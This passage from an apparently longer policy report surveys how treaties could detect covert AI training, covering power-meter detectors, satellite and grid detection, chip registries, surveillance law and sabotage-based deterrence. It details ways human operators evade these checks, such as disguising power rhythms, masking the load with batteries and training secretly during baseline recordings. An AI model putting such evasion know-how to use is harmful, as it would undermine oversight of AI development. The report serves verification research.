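1. The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
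2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, relative to the typical level in that frame.
3. It finds the path through the frames with the highest score, choosing one frequency per frame and subtracting a penalty for each jump in frequency.

score = (total signal strength along the path − total penalty for jumps) / number of frames

Training scores high because its power use fluctuates strongly at a frequency that changes slowly. Inference also makes power use fluctuate, but across a wide range of frequencies, so no smooth path of frequency over time scores high.

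With its threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker detected at least 96% of simulated runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the tracker detected only a third of the runs.

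A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p for each window, which is roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a number that measures the evidence for training:

evidence = 1 / (2 × √p)

The test converts the p-value for each time window into a multiplier, such as 5 for a p-value of 1% or 0.7 for a p-value of 50%. It multiplies these numbers together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days set off the alarm.

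### The price of hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the cycle. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows, and at that setting training took about 2.6 times as long. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than half of the windows. This made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though it didn't slow the chips down.

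One version of this method hid 55% of windows. The day-long test still detected every run within six hours, and the operator needed 267% more computation to train an equally good model. A better version hid 73% of windows and needed 93% more computation. The test detected 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day, and watching longer would have caught almost none of the rest. With 93% more computation, 260 H100s would need about 174 days instead of 90 to do the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run.

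The estimates of extra computation come from training a model with 30 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of Covenant-72B. The power readings are all simulated, because data-centre owners keep such measurements private. The simulated training follows published data, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements.

The assumed rhythm may also be too fast for many large runs. The tracker looks for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Alibaba's engineers said a typical training step on their cloud takes about 30 seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles, but would have to analyse longer stretches of data.

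Other periodic loads also trigger the detector. Inference on large batches of stored requests and an AI chip's power management can both have a similar cycle. Even when the detector correctly identifies training, it can't distinguish a permitted small run from a forbidden large one.

A large battery between the chips and the meter could hide the cycle by supplying power during the peaks and recharging in between. Data-centre owners may install one anyway to protect the grid. The verifier could then meter the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

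### Measurements on a real chip

A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements on real hardware. Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable, on the power supply to an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The detection software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

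The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 1,000 monitored chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

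The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor flags almost all idling as suspicious, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to classify training as permitted and later miss it, with no sign of a fault.

The table compares these two sensors with two others that Kimpson and colleagues describe. The results come from different tests, so they don't show which sensor is most accurate.

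| Sensor | What the verifier needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the data centre's supply | Two readings a second and a meter the operator can't alter | At least 96% of undisguised runs, in simulation |
| Coil on a chip's supply | Access to the server and an honest recording of permitted work | At least 99.9% of stretches of training |
| Very fast probe on a chip's power cables | Access to the server and about ten million readings a second | 97% accuracy |
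| Counters built into the chip | Trust in hardware that the operator controls | 98.2% accuracy, falling to 43–87% for the hardest disguised work |

Power measurements might also reveal low-communication training. Sites that exchange updates only every 20 minutes still coordinate their own chips at every step, which could produce a regular rhythm in their power draw. The rhythm may be weak at a small site, because much of it comes from many chips pausing together. On a single A100, it changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Neither Kimpson study tested a site with 16 chips.

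### What satellites can find

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip. At that rating, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW) before cooling, as much as roughly 108,000 American homes use. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a site of about this size, with 133 MW for its computers and the equivalent of 151,000 H100s. Satellite images show cars parked at the entrances and blurred colours where the cooling fans are turning, strong evidence that two of the buildings are in use.

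Epoch AI recognises AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. It can also estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible equipment changes with a site's size. The last row of the table below draws on Parshall's study of the electricity grid.

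| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 26 kW | Perhaps one extra air-conditioning unit |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test images. It missed all the smaller ones, though Koopmanschap and Barten list only four misses.

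Infrared satellites can detect waste heat directly. SatVu, a thermal-imaging company, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image showing heat from cooling systems and substations at a large data centre in Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, but heat shows only that a site is busy, not what its computers are doing.

An operator could hide even a large site underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but would be extremely difficult to maintain. Building it would require large pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which a verifier could track. Underground sites are much easier to maintain, and an operator could disguise their construction as mining, but they may be easier to detect once built. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that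 nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Small sites on the electricity grid

Parshall calculates the power draw of a 16-chip site from Nvidia's rating. He assumes that real jobs use about 80% of the rated power and that cooling adds 60%:

16 × 1.275 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

This is a five-thousandth of the 130 MW figure, but still a lot for a small building. Chips that train around the clock also keep average draw nearly equal to peak draw, whereas most businesses average about half their peak because they use far less power at night. Parshall examined measurements from 796 buildings that used more than 50 kW on average. Only six typically had an average above 90% of their monthly peak, so an AI site with its own meter would stand out.

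Electricity companies already find smaller loads this way. Sacramento's utility helped police look for cannabis farms by giving them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters to find where electricity was disappearing, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the farms used 20 to 40 kW each, about as much as a 16-chip site.

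The same comparison could reveal an AI site with no meter or a false one. Sensors at the substation might also detect when the site switches on. At one electricity meter with a load of about 1 MW, a sudden increase of 26 kW at night was seven to eight times the background noise. During the day, other equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which could hide an increase of that size.

These methods are much less effective if the operator puts the chips behind the meter of a large, busy customer. They also require trustworthy grid data, which a government has for its own country but not for a rival's. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power.

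### Tracking chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, recommends focusing on AI chips rather than secret data centres. It argues that a state could hide H100s in groups of 5,000, because each group draws about 6 MW and many existing facilities have that much power to spare. Most data centres also contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so inspecting them all would be intrusive and largely pointless. The chip industry is easier to watch because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in fewer than 20 factories.

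A registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors could check the entries by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Wasil and colleagues compare this with the international inspection of nuclear material, which uses numbered seals that reveal tampering.

Chips could also report their own approximate location. A server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

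maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A computer that replies to a server within four milliseconds must be within 600 km of it. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area without revealing the exact building. But anyone who extracts the secret key can answer from somewhere else.

Rahman thinks that location checks on enough chips would prevent hidden distributed training. If a large number of chips stopped responding, that would be a warning sign. Another proposal would require chips to have a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for either measure, so it could take years to cover most of the world's chips.

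### A limit on memory

The draft treaty originally allowed unregistered clusters with the computing speed of up to 16 H100s but did not limit their memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within the speed limit and still hold more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. Rahman proposed closing this gap by requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the draft now includes this limit.

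Rahman estimates that the limit would reduce the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The operator would have to use a smaller model or split each copy between sites, which wastes computation. He estimates that matching the original model's quality would take about five times as many sites, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI, in an announcement published shortly before his paper, said the cost would nearly double.

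The fivefold and 50% figures probably describe different runs. In Rahman's model, all unregistered sites cost roughly the same, so five times as many sites should cost about five times as much. The limit also wouldn't affect his cheapest runs at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, since their sites already have exactly 1,280 GB.

Parshall modified Rahman's model to calculate how many 16-chip sites an operator would need with and without the memory limit. The table also shows how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The figures assume fast connections, sites hidden behind the meters of larger customers in the United States, and inspectors who recognise every site they visit.

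| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites without memory limit | Inspections a year | Sites with memory limit | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 | 15 | 21,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 | 298 | 1,200 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 33,838 | 10 |

The limit makes little difference to the smallest run but multiplies the number of sites for the largest by about 26. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the limit's effect, because the figures without the limit assume that each site has as much memory as it could use. Parshall's worst case for inspectors requires about 40,000 inspections a year for a 10^25 FLOP run and 6,700 for a 10^26 FLOP run.

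A government may not need a 95% chance of success to deter cheating. By a standard argument from arms control, a rational operator cheats only if

chance of getting caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter an operator if the gain it expects equals the penalty, but the chance has to be at least 90% if that gain is nine times the penalty. A state that expected a decisive advantage from a secret model would therefore be very hard to deter.

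### People and money

A project with more sites needs more people, any of whom might report it. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 5% chance of reporting it, independent of the others. With 10 people, the chance of at least one report is 40%, and with 100 people it is 99.4%. Real decisions are not independent, since colleagues share loyalties and fears, but adding people still makes a report more likely.

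MIRI expects a frontier-scale project to need tens of thousands of sites, and considers it impossible to guarantee that every technician who visits them will keep quiet. Much smaller projects could manage with a small team. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain the 131 sites in the table. Electricians, internet installers and building staff might still notice something odd.

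Governments could pay people to report hidden computation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. He rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews in case an employer stops its staff from contacting the verifier.

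Large purchases also leave records. US banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest extending this to unusual purchases of AI hardware. Investigators could compare the reports with customs data to find chips that don't match any declared data centre. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could provide evidence.

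Rahman estimates that the hardware to match the training of Llama 3.1-405B would cost $441 million, and a private company would find it hard to hide that spending. The $1.6 million needed to pass 10^24 FLOP would probably look like an ordinary equipment purchase. An operator could also buy through shell companies, and a state could use secret budgets or domestically made chips.

These investigations can be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has rules for challenge inspections, which a government can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. A tip from an employee or an unexplained delivery could direct inspectors to a particular building, so they wouldn't have to choose at random from 235,000 possible sites.

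### Chips that nobody has traced

Chip tracking will miss any chips that disappeared before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but think roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

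A chip whose owner is unknown isn't necessarily hidden, and governments have better information than public researchers. But a covert project would need far fewer than a million chips. Even Rahman's $3.8 billion project would use only about 0.5% of the world's supply, so a registry that missed one chip in 200 could miss the whole project. A project that exceeded the draft treaty's limit with two 16-chip sites would use about one chip in 470,000.

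Smuggling creates the same problem after tracking begins, since a few dozen chips are much easier to divert in transit than tens of thousands. A distributed run can also combine older, unregistered chips with newer ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control almost all new chips, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. The search for hidden chips would then be a one-time task at the start of an agreement. MIRI similarly proposes locating and tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day its treaty takes effect. Chips that escaped the search could remain useful for years, but their owner would have trouble replacing them as they broke down or became obsolete.

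## Surveillance, privacy and trust between states

Searching a country's internet lines for hidden training means examining the traffic of people nobody suspects. In the earlier example of 600 hidden sites among 100 million lines, the search covers about 167,000 innocent lines for every line that serves a hidden site. Monitoring a declared data centre affects only the company that runs it, which has agreed to the monitoring, and its customers, who may not have agreed. American and European courts would probably treat these two cases very differently.

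### American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is good reason to expect evidence in a particular place. But these rules apply only to searches, and for decades collecting metadata usually didn't count as one.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the numbers a suspect dialled from home. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given the numbers to the phone company and so couldn't expect them to stay private. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), a federal appeals court applied this "third-party doctrine" to the internet addresses a suspect contacted and the total volume of data passing through his account, the same kinds of information a search for hidden training would use. By 2014 the doctrine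 gave the government access to records of the websites people visit and whom they email, according to *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* (Thompson, 2014).

The Supreme Court has since made an exception for location. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) held that police conduct a search when they obtain days of location records from a phone company. IELR Blog's *With Carpenter v. United States, Supreme Court Edges Fourth Amendment Doctrine* (2018) noted that Chief Justice Roberts called the decision narrow and left *Smith* in place. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held in June that obtaining even two hours of someone's location data is a search, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

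That reasoning could apply well beyond location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that it casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information and may affect searches of large databases for an unknown suspect. Scanning every provider's records for signs of training would be a search of that kind. But Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, points to a 2025 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. Flow records from an office also reveal much less about anyone's life than a phone's movements do. A government could still defend provider-wide scanning under *Smith*, but its case is weaker than it was before June.

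A search for unknown computing sites would probably also need a new law. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress responded in 2015 by barring intelligence agencies from using several surveillance laws to collect such records without naming a specific person, account or similar target, and a search for unknown sites has no such target to name.

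Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. This could help them watch a known foreign laboratory, but not scan everybody's traffic. Congress allowed the law to lapse on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection may continue under existing court approvals until they expire. After that, agencies will generally have to show a court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The president can authorise some surveillance without a court, including of communication lines that only foreign powers use. That might cover a foreign state's private link between two known sites, but it wouldn't help agencies find the sites.

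The approvals expire on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of late November, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates were demanding major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. Democratic support had collapsed earlier in the year after President Trump picked a loyalist mortgage official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Any law on AI monitoring would face the same difficulty, because legislators would have to trust future officials as well as current ones.

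At a declared data centre, the owner's consent removes most of these obstacles. Counting the bytes that pass between the centre's machines reveals little about its customers. An audit that reruns customers' prompts is more sensitive, because prompts are content. In *Chatrie* the Court compared location records to emails and photos, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. An audit law would therefore need to protect customers separately, for example by keeping their prompts inside a closed facility.

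### European law

The European Union has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), its Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep all their customers' traffic and location data for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that member states can't order such general retention even to fight serious crime.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) made an exception for national security, allowing a member state to order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the order. The judgment also requires a serious threat to national security and independent review for automated analysis of everyone's traffic data, which is very close to scanning for training. The criteria for flagging someone must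 be specific and reliable, and a person must re-examine each flag before the authorities act against anyone.

A permanent scan to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers would almost certainly fail these tests. A temporary scan might pass if a government had good evidence of a hostile state's secret project, but its officials would have to re-examine each flag, including those on about 100,000 innocent customers in the earlier example.

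In a 2024 case about online piracy, the Court relaxed its limits on retaining internet addresses. It allowed general retention even for minor offences, provided that companies store the addresses separately from other data so that nobody can build a profile of a customer. That would help investigators identify the customer behind a flagged address, but not scan the traffic. The Court's judgments apply when a state gives orders to communications companies, so an intelligence agency that taps a cable itself is subject only to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

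The retention judgments concern public communications services and so don't cover traffic between a company's own chips. Data-protection law would still apply if auditors handled prompts that identify customers.

### How private is metadata?

Supporters of monitoring can argue that metadata is less intrusive than content. A flow record contains nothing anyone wrote or said. Software searching these records for signs of AI training would flag only a few of them, and officials would see only those.

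There is strong evidence that some kinds of metadata reveal private information. At one stage of the *Chatrie* investigation, Google gave police two hours of location data on nine unnamed people, which showed visits to homes, a school and a hospital. McDonald and Bar Or found that encrypted traffic can also reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice concluded that the profile such data provides is no less sensitive than the content of communications. Traffic analysis is also easy to automate, which makes metadata easier to misuse at scale.

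Traffic metadata can mean anything from a monthly total to a minute-by-minute log of someone's contacts. Providers could protect privacy by reporting less of it, but a detector would then have less data to analyze.

| What the provider reports | What it reveals about innocent customers | What the detector loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every flow record | Which services they use, and when | Nothing |
| Hourly volumes, without addresses | When they are probably at home or at work | Shared contacts and short rhythms |
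| Monthly total for each line | Roughly how heavily they use the internet | Shared contacts and all rhythms |
| Number of lines above a set total | Almost nothing | Any way to identify a suspicious line |

A participant in the Covenant-72B run uploaded about 4 TB a month, so a monthly total would distinguish the participant from an ordinary household but not from a business with large backups. The pattern of shared contacts is probably the most useful evidence in a search, but it is also the most intrusive to collect. Traffic totals are far more useful at a declared data centre, where the rule itself may limit total traffic.

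Another way to collect less is to reveal information in stages. In the *Chatrie* case, Google first gave police data on 19 phones without names, then more data on nine of them, and finally the identities of three users. An internet provider could run a detector itself, report the flagged lines without names, and identify a customer only when other evidence supported the suspicion. Justice Jackson thought the *Chatrie* search unconstitutional because no judge supervised the later stages and Google and the police had too much discretion. A law on AI monitoring could require a judge's approval at each stage. But the provider would still have to analyse everyone's traffic first, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a warrant can authorise anything comparable.

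### Detection and espionage

States also have secrets to protect. Flow records like those LLMPrism used at Huawei would let a rival government estimate how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips and notice when a large run starts or breaks down. Records from a whole country's networks would also expose the communications of its armed forces and intelligence agencies. A list of a country's computing sites would help anyone planning an attack on its AI industry.

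Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge a rival's compliance may also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Daley argues that AI makes this problem circular. Better analysis catches more cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same records, so states have reason to hand over less. Having fewer records leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

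If this is right, a better detector could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China therefore limits what each side sees. Both countries would have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use that nobody can secretly alter, compare them with chip inventories, and request restricted access to a site if the two didn't match. Both governments might trust such a body with summaries from declared data centres, but it is hard to imagine either giving it flow records from an entire national network.

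### Earthquakes and explosions

A dispute over nuclear testing shows how ambiguous signals can block a treaty. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections could reassure the country doing them, but could also give it opportunities to spy. The negotiators had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

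Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not results from seismology. To see what was at stake, suppose that 50 tremors a year remain unexplained and that inspectors choose at random which to investigate.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
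| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Either three or seven inspections would probably miss a single test. Seven would probably catch a series of five tests, but three probably wouldn't. A government's choice between them therefore depends on whether it fears one test or a long programme.

Seismologists looking for nuclear tests had some advantages over anyone looking for secret training. Any resemblance between an earthquake and an explosion is accidental, and seismic waves travel through the ground to instruments in other countries. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article by Panda with James McKeon (2026), gives the monitoring network of the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as an example of entirely remote verification. Traffic monitoring can't work like that without access to the other country's cables.

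False alarms are in one respect easier to resolve for AI than for nuclear tests, because a flagged building has an owner who can explain it and an earthquake does not. Suppose the US accuses China of training a model at a site that is really sending backups. China could produce the site's logs, but the US might suspect forgery. China could also run the backups again while inspectors check whether the same traffic pattern appears, or let inspectors count the chips with sensitive equipment covered. Each of these options reveals more than the one before. If the building belongs to an intelligence agency, China might refuse all of them and look guilty.

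A government that accuses another of hiding a large computing project may be unable to show its evidence, because that could expose how its spies obtained it. Clearing one building also doesn't prove that there is no secret project elsewhere. Nearly all the flags in a national search of network traffic would be false alarms, so a government that made accusations based on flags alone would almost always be wrong. After a few such mistakes, other governments might not believe a correct accusation.

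### How much certainty is enough?

Some arms-control specialists think verification only has to make large-scale cheating risky. Paul Nitze, a US negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. At civilian nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, according to Panda and McKeon. They warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case, because uncertainty about an adversary's abilities can itself encourage costly behaviour. By this standard, monitoring can still be worthwhile even if it would miss a few small sites.

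The opposing view is that one undetected AI project could be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that used AI to automate AI research might gain an advantage that lasts years or indefinitely. The first superintelligent AI might help its owner defeat every rival, whereas a hidden nuclear warhead only adds to an arsenal. In that case, a government might discover the violation too late to respond, and even a 90% chance of detection may seem too low.

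Daley argues that a country expecting a small lead to be temporary has reason to accept monitoring, because it also gets warning of what its rival is doing, while a country expecting its own lead to become permanent has reason to refuse. No verification system can create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Panda and McKeon similarly consider politics, rather than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification, though they recommend doing the technical work now.

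How much certainty is needed also depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Under the draft treaty, Rahman's hypothetical $3.8 billion project would train a model far more than any lawful one. If an agreement only required countries to declare their large runs, the project's rivals could openly train models with more than a hundred times as much computation, and failing to detect the project would probably do little harm. The case for tolerating some uncertainty is therefore strong for an agreement to exchange warnings and considerably weaker for a ban like the draft treaty, where violations are also much smaller and easier to hide.

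### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that countries will keep a treaty without the threat of force. They expect governments to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to achieve dominance or escape human control. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Spies would monitor a project, and insiders or hackers would then secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start such a project.

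The threat works only if rivals can detect the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals usually can, because frontier training needs enormous sites and hackers can get into most companies through employees' phones or messaging software. Building underground would take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. These are good reasons to expect rivals to notice a project in a single giant data centre run by a well-known company.

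They are less convincing for a state project that nobody knows about. Hackers need to know whose phones to attack, and Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out large hidden sites. Seeing a building also doesn't reveal how capable the model inside is. The threat of attack gives a state more reason to hide its chips or spread them over many sites, which would make its projects harder to see.

Mistakes would be much more dangerous than under a treaty, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre that only serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often turn out unpredictably even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a government whose run failed for ordinary reasons might wrongly blame a rival and retaliate.

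Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than rely on espionage alone. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a site's code and report only whether the site is creating dangerous new models, which would reveal far less than a human inspector might learn. They call the idea speculative and expect it to help in a more distant future, when AI development needs fewer chips or is less centralised. But an AI inspector can examine only the sites it is taken to, so it wouldn't alert a government to a project the government didn't already suspect.
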